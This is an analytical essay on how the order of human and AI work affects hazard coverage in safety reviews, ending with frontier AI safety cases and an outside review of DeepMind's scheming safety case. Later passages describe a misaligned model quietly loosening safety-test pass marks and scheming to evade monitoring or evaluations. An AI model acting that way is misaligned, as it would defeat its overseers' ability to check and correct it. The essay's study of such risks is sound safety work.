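*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) comes closer to measuring omissions. In its experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested a replacement. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different one.

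Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make them think first. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it.

| Share of answers | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the ingredient the AI had omitted | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
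| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The first row is similar to a discovery rate for hazards the AI omitted. Showing people the AI's suggestion immediately cut that rate by more than 80%, and cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the loss. As with the invoice agent, the AI raised the overall score but made people worse at noticing what the AI had missed.

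The drop probably overstates the danger for hazard reviewers. Each participant could choose only one ingredient, so accepting the AI's suggestion meant giving up any other, but a reviewer can list both forged invoices and duplicate payments. They were also untrained participants with little at stake.

People who answered first did not do significantly better than those who waited or clicked. So a company might get some of the benefit by giving reviewers the design notes in the morning and the AI's draft in the afternoon, provided they spend the time in between thinking about hazards.

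Cognitive forcing barely changed the overall score because people did better when the AI was wrong but also seem to have rejected some of its good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was correct, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with about 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so reviewers' complaints about having to write a list first are weak evidence against the practice.

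### Radiologists who record a reading first

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes a second-reader approach to medical imaging, in which a radiologist reads the image before seeing the AI's analysis, and says many approved products work this way. In the concurrent approach, the radiologist sees the image and the analysis together.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested both approaches on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's judgments from the start, and eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing them.

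Radiologists who saw the AI's judgments from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgments first. The first group also agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts usually agree about, the first group's accuracy was 96% when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for the second. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%.

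By a rough estimate from the same data, radiologists who saw the AI's judgments at once found 73% of the findings the AI had missed, and those who judged the images themselves first found 75%. These figures cover only the kinds of finding on which experts usually agree. The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI missed only about 16 findings of any kind across the 40 images, so the study could have failed to detect a moderate effect.

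This result is far more reassuring than the food experiment's. One likely reason is that the radiologists decided on each finding separately, so agreeing with the AI about one did not rule out another. Hazard reviewers can also judge each hazard separately. But the radiologists had a checklist of every possible finding, including those the AI had missed. If the invoice agent's reviewer had a form that included the question "Can the agent pay twice?", it would matter much less that the draft omitted that hazard.

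Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a report on mammography, adds to the concern about showing the AI's result first. It warns that a "clean" AI reading can suppress a radiologist's own visual search and may be when a cancer is most likely to be missed. Radiologists coped well with false alarms, however. Likewise, a draft with too many entries might do less harm to a reviewer's judgment than one with no entries for part of the system.

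A list can also influence people when it only offers possibilities. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI gave some clinicians a list of treatment plans to consider. They chose a listed plan 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for clinicians who had no help. When the list was poor, the rate also rose, from 1.8% to 17.8%. Labelling the invoice agent's draft "threats to consider" would probably not stop the reviewer from focusing on its twelve attacks.

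### Attachment to a first answer

The eight radiologists who went first could revise their readings after seeing the AI's, but changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments. Forty-seven of those changes added a finding the AI had flagged. The published percentages imply that the radiologists had initially left out roughly 450 flagged findings, so they accepted only about one in ten. They were right to reject many of them, since only 52% of the AI's flags matched the expert consensus. But the AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group, so they probably rejected some correct advice too.

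At that rate, the invoice agent's reviewer would add fewer than one of the six hazards that appear only in the AI's draft. Having reviewers make their own list first would then lose most of its benefit.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a similar pattern in simulated medical emergencies. People who had already chosen a wrong answer switched in only 15 of the 66 cases where the AI then recommended the correct one. The same reluctance can protect people from bad advice, since those who had already answered correctly almost always kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

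People can rely too little on numerical advice and still follow it when it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's. Moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice were well intentioned and independent. For example, a reviewer who puts the chance of a database being stolen at 10%, then reads an independent estimate of 30%, might settle on 16% when 20% would be better.

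The 28 pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment relied on advice more heavily. They estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI's estimates influenced their second answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Wrong advice overturned initially correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. A threat model that the reviewer wrote last year may therefore offer less protection than a list finished on the morning of the review.

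*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians were most accurate when they made an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. It compared them with physicians who had no AI and physicians who had AI advice from the start, all thinking aloud as they worked. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The paper attributes this to more thorough work on the case and closer attention to the AI's reasoning.

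The reasoning may explain why these physicians accepted good advice more readily than the veterinary radiologists, who saw only a flag and a confidence score. Explanations also seem to have helped in an imaging study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, where researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's recommendations. Explanations made radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice that they saw first, and less likely to abandon a correct reading when wrong advice came later.

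A draft threat model should therefore explain how each threat could happen, so that a reviewer who has already written a list has a reason to add to it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest making radiologists write down why they disagree with the AI on critical findings. A company could similarly keep every draft entry on the final list unless the reviewer records why it isn't a real hazard.

### When the AI sees the reviewer's list

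In Siddique's version of the human-first order, the AI receives the reviewer's list before adding to it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's diagnoses first. Others wrote their own, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then revised them.

The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it does not seem to have done so. Its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. When the AI had not seen a physician's answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a comparable physician in only 3%.

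An AI list that mostly repeats the reviewer's own hazards would defeat much of the purpose of asking for one. If the invoice agent's reviewer pastes in ten hazards and the AI returns eight of them in different words, the reviewer may take the overlap as a sign that little is missing. The simplest remedy is to generate the AI's list before the reviewer writes theirs, or in a separate session, and to show it to the reviewer only after they have finished.

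Physicians who went first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. Those who saw the AI's view first scored 85%. The gap between 82% and 85% could be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but physicians who saw the AI's view first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI echoed physicians who went first, which may have contributed by giving them fewer new suggestions. The AI also scored close to 90% alone, so following it closely was usually a good strategy. None of these scores measure how often physicians found what the AI had missed.

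In *It Depends on the Timing*, an online experiment in which teams developed a new product, teams also made better decisions when a chatbot helped them in the first half of the task than in the second. But this chatbot supplied information critical to the decision. Reviewers need such facts early too, including how the invoice agent connects to the bank. An AI could describe the system at the start while the company holds back the list of threats.

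### Separate lists

Research on group brainstorming supports having reviewers make their own list first. Qin and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Kohn and Smith, who found that seeing other people's ideas made ideas less diverse and led to fixation. They also cite Nijstad and Stroebe's argument that an example at the wrong moment can interrupt a person's train of thought, so that some ideas never emerge. In the Swiss classroom experiment, students who shared ideas live had fewer of their own when an AI joined in, which fits that account.

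If the reviewer and the AI work separately, neither can interrupt or steer the other, but the reviewer may try less hard knowing that the AI is writing a list too. UW–Madison's *Tool or Teammate?* reports that in an unfinished study, people have so far often produced more initial ideas without AI help. Lyn van Swol, a professor involved in the research, says that people who brainstorm alone before joining a group want to impress the others. Ika Dai, the graduate student running the study, says that people who expect help from an AI tend to make less effort. A company could counter this by recording who found each hazard and reading the reviewer's list before merging it with the AI's.

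*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a parallel order that is already routine in breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and an arbitration step settles disagreements. Merging hazard lists is harder than reconciling two mammogram readings. The radiologists answer the same question about the same image, but a reviewer and an AI may describe the same hazard in very different words or put several hazards under one heading.

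Merging the two lists carelessly can undo the benefit of writing them separately. Suppose the reviewer writes "pays twice if the bank is slow", and the AI's draft has an entry called "fraudulent payments". Someone in a hurry might decide that both concern wrong payments and keep only the draft's more polished entry, which would leave the duplicate payment off the final list.

Having an AI merge the two lists doesn't remove the problem. Everett and colleagues told their AI to compare its view with the physician's, but it left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where the physician had gone first. Keeping both original lists would let a second person check that every entry either appears in the merged version or has a recorded reason for its removal.

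With only one reviewer, the parallel order is much like the human-first order, because the same person writes a list and then decides what to add from the AI's. Someone else would have no list of their own to defend, which is a good reason to have them merge the two lists.

### Questions instead of a list

An AI could also help by asking questions instead of proposing hazards. For example, it might ask the person reviewing the invoice agent, "Which steps could succeed without the agent knowing?" The reviewer would still have to think of the bank server.

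The closest evidence is in *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026). In the first experiment, 486 people each proposed a new use for an existing car feature, such as the cameras. Some had GPT-4.1 rewrite their idea. For others, it supplied facts and analogies and then asked questions, or it offered suggestions. The rest used an ordinary chat or worked alone. The measure of diversity was how far each idea lay from its group's average.

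| | Diversity | Quality | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI asks questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |
| AI makes suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |
| No AI | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |

The ideas that the AI rewrote were the best on average but also the least varied. In a sample of 20 conversations from each AI condition, 90% of the people whose ideas the AI had rewritten accepted the result without developing it further. In the question condition, one person began with car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras also worked in low light, the person proposed a system for detecting threats.

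The questions may not be why ideas stayed varied, because people using an ordinary chat had equally varied ideas. A second experiment, in which 640 people proposed products for students, confirmed that questions led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite. But questions did no better than rewriting in several steps, and ordinary chat did better than questions. Suggestions made ideas more alike in the first experiment but did well in the second. The only result that held in both experiments is that a single AI rewrite gave the least variety of any form of AI help.

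Neither experiment tested whether people should work alone before using the AI. People in the question, suggestion and rewriting conditions all wrote a first idea alone, so the experiments compared what happened afterwards. Each person also submitted only one idea, so the diversity scores can't show whether questions help one reviewer think of more kinds of hazard. The scores are more relevant to whether five companies' threat models all have the same gaps.

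An AI's questions can also miss hazards. If a model leaves slow servers out of its analysis, its questions are unlikely to cover them, so the reviewer should also use questions from a fixed procedure such as STPA.

### Choosing an order

The evidence moderately favours having a trained reviewer and the AI each write a list without seeing the other's. The reviewer can then read the AI's list and add to their own, and a second person can merge the two. A reviewer with little training or time may still do better by seeing the AI's draft first, because most of these experiments found that AI help raised the overall score.

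| Order | Evidence | Cost in time | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | People chose an ingredient the AI had omitted 8% of the time, against 49% without AI, in *To Trust or to Think*. Radiologists showed no clear loss in the study by Fogliato and colleagues. | Usually the lowest, though the reviewer must check every entry | The reviewer searches less wherever the draft lists nothing |
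| Human-first | Physicians did best this way in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, but Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage. | From no measurable increase for radiologists to 24% more for the writers in the study by Qin and colleagues | Attachment to one's own list, or an AI that repeats the list it has seen |
| Parallel | Indirect support from group brainstorming; no direct test on hazards | A full search by the reviewer, then checking and merging | A careless merge, or less effort from a reviewer who expects the AI to cover the gaps |
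| AI asks questions | More varied ideas than a single AI rewrite in both experiments by Maier and colleagues, but no consistent advantage over ordinary chat | More mental effort than accepting a rewrite; no direct measure for hazard reviews | The questions leave out whatever the AI has not considered |

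## How much coverage would each order of work lose or gain?

Siddique has proposed formulas for the coverage each order of work would produce in hazard analysis for robots, vehicles and other physical systems that use AI. The formulas help show what the choice of order depends on, although some of the published comparisons between orders are wrong.

### Four mechanisms and four workflows

Siddique calls the way an AI's draft narrows a reviewer's thinking a "competence shadow". When the AI drafts first, four mechanisms produce this effect, and each reduces the reviewer's ability to find what the draft omits. The last column of the table adds these mechanisms one at a time, assuming an AI that finds 65% of hazards and a reviewer who would find 85% alone.

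| Mechanism | What happens to the reviewer | Assumed share of ability left | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 94.8% |
| Scope framing | Thinks mainly of hazards that fit the draft's categories | 80% | 88.8% |
| Attention allocation | Spends most of the time checking entries | 30% | 72.1% |
| Confidence asymmetry | Drops some hazards because the AI did not list them | 70% | 70.0% |
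| Time compression | Gets less time because the draft took only minutes | 60% | 68.0% |

The formula for the AI-first order is

coverage = *a* + (1 − *a*) × [1 − (1 − *s* × *h*)ᵏ].

As before, *a* is the share of hazards that the AI's draft includes. *h* is the share one reviewer would find alone, and *k* is the number of reviewers. The four shares in the table multiply to give *s*, which is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The part in square brackets is the rate at which reviewers find hazards the draft omits. With one reviewer, it is *s* × *h*, or 8.6%, so coverage is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68. If this reviewer had worked without the AI, coverage would have been 17 percentage points higher.

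Siddique compares the AI-first workflow with three others: parallel, human-first, and one in which people do all the safety reasoning while the AI formats documents, fills in templates and checks references to standards.

| Workflow | Reviewers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 1 | 85% |
| AI-first | 1 | 68% |
| AI for clerical work only | 1 | 84% |
| Parallel | 3 | 88% |
| Human-first | 1 | 90% |

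Siddique calls these inputs illustrative and "not empirically measured in safety engineering workflows", but says the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values.

Attention allocation causes the largest drop, but the formula probably overstates its effect. It assumes that a reviewer with 30% of the time finds 30% as much, but people usually find the easy hazards early. Suppose instead that a hazard is equally likely to turn up in any hour of searching. The two mechanisms that take up time leave the reviewer with 18% of the original hours. An 85% discovery rate would then fall to 29%, compared with 15% in Siddique's version. Even so, AI-first coverage would rise only from 68% to 71%.

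### Why the published comparison is uneven

The 88% for the parallel order is based on three reviewers, while the 68% for the AI-first order is based on one. With three reviewers, the AI-first formula gives about 73%, which is still 15 points lower. But the AI contributes almost nothing to the 88%, since the parallel formula gives 87.8% even if the AI finds no hazards.

The parallel formula also fails with one reviewer. It is

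coverage = 1 − *ρ* × *m* − (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − *h*)ᵏ × (1 − *a*),

where *ρ* is the share of hazards for which the reviewers and the AI have a common blind spot, and *m* is the chance that they all miss such a hazard. Siddique sets these to 0.3 and 0.4. With one reviewer, coverage comes out at 84%, which is below the 85% that the reviewer finds alone. That is impossible for a merged list, since it contains everything the reviewer found.

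The formula is wrong because it adds shared misses on top of a reviewer's ordinary misses. A reviewer who misses 40% of the hazards in the blind spot and 15% of the rest would find only 77.5% of all hazards working alone, which is inconsistent with the 85% figure.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a consistent alternative, which they developed for software that helps people read mammograms:

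share that both miss = (share the AI misses × share the reviewer misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive when hazards that are hard for the AI also tend to be hard for the reviewer, and zero when their misses are unrelated. In Siddique's example, unrelated misses would leave 0.35 × 0.15, or about 5%, of hazards undiscovered, so the AI and one reviewer would together find about 95%. If the misses of both included the same 12% of hazards, and their other misses were unrelated, they would find about 87%. Coverage could not fall below 85%, however much their misses overlapped.

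The human-first result has a related problem. Siddique's text places this order between the AI-first and parallel orders, but its 90% coverage is higher than the parallel order's 88%. This is probably because only the parallel formula subtracts shared blind spots. Without that subtraction, one reviewer would reach 95% in the parallel order and 90% in the human-first order. The human-first figure would then be lower because Siddique assumes that the reviewer's list constrains the AI and that the reviewer rejects 30% of what the AI adds.

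Siddique also calculates how good an AI must be for the AI-first order to match the reviewer alone. The paper gives 74%, but its own formula gives 84%. A team that relied on the printed figure could adopt an AI that reduced its coverage to 76%.

### A stronger AI and a weaker reviewer

The AI-first order looks so bad partly because the example pairs an excellent reviewer with a mediocre AI. Suppose instead that the AI finds 85% of hazards and the reviewer finds 50%, with everything else unchanged.

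| Workflow, one reviewer | AI finds 65%, reviewer 85% | AI finds 85%, reviewer 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 85% | 50% |
| AI-first | 68% | 86% |
| Human-first | 90% | 71% |
| Parallel, unrelated misses | 95% | 92.5% |

The AI-first order now finds far more hazards than the reviewer alone, even though the draft harms the reviewer's search as much as before. It also beats the human-first order, because a reviewer who rejects 30% of a strong AI's additions loses many real hazards. The parallel order is still best in both cases, provided that whoever merges the lists keeps every real hazard.

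Whether the AI-first order finds fewer hazards than using no AI therefore depends heavily on how many the AI finds compared with the reviewer. If the reviewer alone finds 50% of the hazards, the AI-first order finds more than that once the AI finds about 47%.

### An estimate from code review

The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues provides a rough check on the assumed loss. If reviewers kept all of the 42% of planted defects on ChatGPT's list and ended with 50%, they added 8 points from the 58% that it had omitted:

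discovery rate for omitted defects = (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58 ≈ 14%.

Unaided reviewers also found 50% of all the defects. At face value, this means starting from ChatGPT's review cut the discovery rate by almost three quarters, similar to the fall in the invoice example.

But the estimate subtracts an average from a median, and it is sensitive to small changes in the figure for the final reviews. If the true average in those reviews were 45%, the discovery rate would be 5%; at 55%, it would be 22%. Reviewers also kept only 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. If they kept real defects at the same rate, they must have found about 22% of the defects ChatGPT omitted to reach the same total.

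The omitted defects may also have been harder to find, in which case 50% is too high a benchmark. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), readers working without the software recognised 90% of the cancers that it had marked correctly, but only 46% of those on films where it had marked nothing. If defects in code followed the same ratio, unaided reviewers would have found about 36% of the defects that ChatGPT omitted.

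The loss could therefore be as large as a fall from 50% to 14% or as small as a fall from 36% to 22%. In either case, a list merging ChatGPT's defects with an unaided reviewer's would have covered more than the 50% that reviewers achieved. It would have covered an estimated 71% if the omitted defects were no harder to find than the others, and 63% if they were harder in the same proportion as the cancers.

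### How much of the reviewer's search survives?

Alberdi and colleagues also measured the loss in detection on items that the software omitted. Twenty film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks, and 19 others examined the same films without them. Thirty sets contained cancer, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software missed. On the films where the software marked nothing, readers with the software recognised 21% of cancers, compared with 46% for those without it. Excluding cancers that were probably invisible on the film, the figures were 33% and 54%.

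The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap. Readers with the software did somewhat worse even on cancers that it had marked correctly, though that difference could be due to chance.

The readers with software were told to examine each film before looking at the software's marks, but they did not have to record an opinion first. Strigini and colleagues point out that people given such instructions may unconsciously reverse the order. A company that wants its reviewers to go first should therefore collect their hazard lists before it shows them the AI's draft.

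*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on judgments closer to AI oversight, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. The researchers collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. In one condition, an AI suggested up to three answers. In another, it split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

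The table compares how often people succeeded with and without AI assistance in cases where the AI had failed. The last column gives the assisted success rate as a share of the unassisted rate.

| Evidence | Unaided | With AI | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddique, assumed | 85% | 9% | 10% |
| Ingredient choice in *To Trust or to Think* | 49% | 8% | 16% |
| Tufano and colleagues, rough estimate | 36–50% | 14–22% | 28–61% |
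| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked films | 46% | 21% | 46% |
| Shi and colleagues, suggested answers | 37% | 21% | 56% |
| Shi and colleagues, divided questions | 36% | 22% | 60% |

All of these losses are smaller than the one Siddique assumes, and the veterinary radiologists in the previous section showed almost no loss. Siddique's figure includes the effect of a shorter deadline, which the experiments did not impose, but without it the remaining share would rise only to 17%.

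About half is a reasonable working assumption for a reviewer who reads the draft first, but it is very uncertain. Shi and colleagues' raters answered set questions and did not have to search for missing hazards. The comparison between conditions was also observational, and it defined failures using AI answers that were not always the advice raters saw. None of these studies measured an expert overseer with several days to examine a frontier model.

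If the reviewer in Siddique's original example kept half of their ability, AI-first coverage would be 80%. That is much better than 68%, but 5 points below what this unusually good reviewer would find alone.

### Better drafts and shared blind spots

The cost of choosing the AI-first order over the parallel order depends on three quantities:

loss in coverage = share the draft omits × unaided discovery rate for omitted hazards × share of that rate lost by reading first.

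The next table assumes that reading the draft first halves a reviewer's discovery rate. Without the draft, the reviewer is assumed to find 50% of all hazards. They also find 50% of the hazards the draft omits if their blind spots differ from the draft's, but only 20% if the blind spots are shared.

| Draft covers | Separate blind spots: parallel / AI-first | Shared blind spots: parallel / AI-first |
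|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% / 70% | 68% / 64% |
| 85% | 92.5% / 88.8% | 88% / 86.5% |
| 95% | 97.5% / 96.3% | 96% / 95.5% |

The order matters most when the draft is weak and the reviewer knows things the AI doesn't. When the draft is strong and the reviewer tends to miss the same hazards as the AI, an independent search adds little, no matter when it's done. The team might then do better to spend the time bringing in an accountant or testing the invoice agent with a slow bank server.

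AI drafts are improving. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that the share of bugs caught by the best AI code reviewer rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026. But a better draft adds to the merged list only if it includes hazards that the reviewer would have missed. If the invoice agent's draft gained two hazards, the merged list would still contain 16 if the reviewer had already found both, and 18 if the reviewer had found neither.

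Strigini and colleagues make the same point with hypothetical mammography figures. The share of cancers that readers missed fell from 18.9% to 18.7% when the software missed 90% fewer easy cancers, and from 18.9% to 17.1% when it missed 90% fewer difficult ones, although difficult cancers were only a tenth of cases.

The evidence is mixed on how much people and AI share blind spots. The best AI code reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and 64.2% of those that people found only after the code had been accepted. Bugs that human reviewers miss therefore seem harder for the AI too, but it still catches most of them.

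The overlap looks smaller in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which examined files of instructions for AI agents. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the person caught a concern that the AI missed. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of people's comments but only 5.4% of the AI's. Three AI reviewers then examined changes on which people had raised 1,912 concerns, and none reproduced more than 3.9% of those concerns. The scoring was strict, though, and many concerns were about whether a rule should exist, which is more a matter of judgment than whether code contains a bug.

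A second AI is probably a poor substitute for an independent person. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, compared with 0.60 between two models. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Yet they all missed the same seven, each of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, which probably made their misses overlap more. Litvak did not test whether people would have noticed the deletions.

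Shared blind spots can also give a reviewer false confidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. In the model, this double-counting can make people's decisions worse than they would be without advice. A reviewer could make the same mistake if their own list and the AI's draft came from the same design notes.

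*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly finds that current models do not naturally meet the conditions under which combining human and AI forecasts beats either alone. Hazard lists are easier to combine than single decisions or forecasts, because a team can keep both the human and the AI entries.

As drafts improve, the AI-first order therefore becomes a better choice for teams that would otherwise lack the resources for a thorough review. The human-first order becomes riskier if reviewers reject too many of the AI's entries. The parallel order still covers the most hazards, but its lead shrinks, and each extra hazard takes more of the reviewer's time to find. For an ordinary invoice agent, that extra time may eventually outweigh the benefit. It is easier to justify for a frontier model, where a single omitted hazard could cause enormous harm.

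## How are safety cases and evaluation plans for frontier AI drafted and reviewed?

Reviewers of a frontier model often start from the developer's safety case. The developer has already decided which hazards to discuss, and that choice can influence reviewers, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a published safety case an AI wrote. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines an argument from Google DeepMind but doesn't establish whether AI helped to write it. The paper is therefore evidence about how a developer's document frames a review, not about AI drafts in particular.

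AI can also affect a safety case that it did not write. The same paper states that Gemini models already write and review safety-critical code at DeepMind. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could loosen the pass mark in a safety test by too little for code reviewers to notice. Someone checking the safety case would then see an appropriate test but an incorrect result. If a draft omits a hazard, however, the reviewer has no test or result for that hazard to check.

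Using AI to write the safety case could make the framing worse if managers set shorter deadlines as a result, or if the AI repeats the same omissions at several companies. To find out whether authorship matters in other ways, researchers could give some reviewers an AI-written safety case and others a developer-written one, with the same hazards removed from both.

### Looking for support

Safety engineers worried about one-sided safety cases long before AI could draft them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she recommends trying to show that it is unsafe.

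In a well-known example, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise.

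This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. It differs from fixation, and correcting one may not correct the other. A reviewer who badly wants to prove the invoice agent unsafe might attack all twelve entries in its threat model and still not think of the slow bank server.

### Searching for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, is meant to counter confirmation bias by making people search for "defeaters", which are anything that casts doubt on part of the argument. For example, a developer might claim that it would take a dangerous model offline within a day, and cite a successful drill as evidence. One defeater for that claim is the possibility that executives would ignore the emergency procedure because a shutdown costs too much.

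In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues proposed using this method for frontier AI. They worry that developers will reason towards the conclusion they want. A developer who hopes to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might unintentionally choose an especially difficult test, which the model then fails. Their checklist therefore includes whether anyone has looked for evidence against the safety claim, for example by replacing such a test with an easier one.

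A team with varied backgrounds starts the search for defeaters by challenging its own argument. Colleagues who did not help write the safety case then look for further flaws, and outside reviewers do the same after them. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the opposing biases of the defence and the prosecution largely correct each other.

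That comparison works better for judging a known hazard than for finding an omitted one. Defence and prosecution lawyers argue about a particular charge, and neither has much reason to raise a crime that nobody has noticed. The outside reviewers also read the argument last, when it is most polished. Earlier rounds will have removed many gaps, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

Barrett and colleagues suggest some ways to look beyond the written argument, such as holding a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and ask why, and including at least one threat that is absent from the literature. They also cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' different mindset, but one anecdote can't show how much it mattered.

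They also suggest using language models to search for defeaters, and they tested a panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on GPT-4o-mini, that estimated how likely each defeater was to hold up. The experts had assigned roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and saw a summary of the panel's earlier answers before each new round. For seven of the eight defeaters, the average estimate was between 62% and 73%. For the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the training used to test its abilities, the average was 19%.

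The researchers repeated the process ten times and regard it as an advantage that the estimates changed little. But copies of one model that can see one another's answers are likely to agree even when they are wrong. The panel also rated only defeaters that people had already listed, so its estimates don't show whether the list missed any.

Calculations of overall confidence have the same limitation. In one small part of a safety case, Barrett and colleagues found that seven components each needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence overall:

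0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

Suppose the argument omits an independent route to harm that has a 10% chance of making its conclusion false. The conclusion would then have about an 86% chance of being true (0.95 × 0.90), but the calculation would still give 95%. The paper proposes including explicit claims that the argument covers all relevant cases. These claims give reviewers a reason to look for missing cases, though they don't identify them.

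### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, such as knowing how people monitor it, and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

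The six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, although some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on public documents and had no access to any internal hazard analysis.

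After studying Assurance 2.0, each team member read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, modeled the system, and brainstormed routes to severe harm. Finally, members weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment.

The team therefore read DeepMind's argument before listing its own routes to harm, as in the AI-first order. It still found substantial gaps.

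| Part of the argument | In DeepMind's safety case | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| System | Tests of the language model | Ten other components affect safety, including memory, access controls, monitors and human reviewers |
| Place of use | "Internal deployment" | This could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Severe harm | No threshold | The team had to set its own, including losses above 1 billion dollars |
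| Human oversight | People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | Past accidents contradict this |
| Test results | The model lacks the necessary stealth or awareness | The tests only weakly support this for a deployed system |

If an employee mistakenly gave a model excessive permissions or sensitive information, the model might cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness. This possibility directly challenges DeepMind's theory. Tests could correctly show that the model lacks both abilities and still fail to reveal this danger.

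The reviewers support their point about oversight with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike accident clearly supports their argument.

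The safety case's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers much more than scheming. The reviewers understood DeepMind to have chosen this wording deliberately, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. Much of the text, however, suggests that the document covers only scheming. If so, a defender could fairly object that neither accident involved scheming, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model would need another document to cover accidents caused by excessive permissions.

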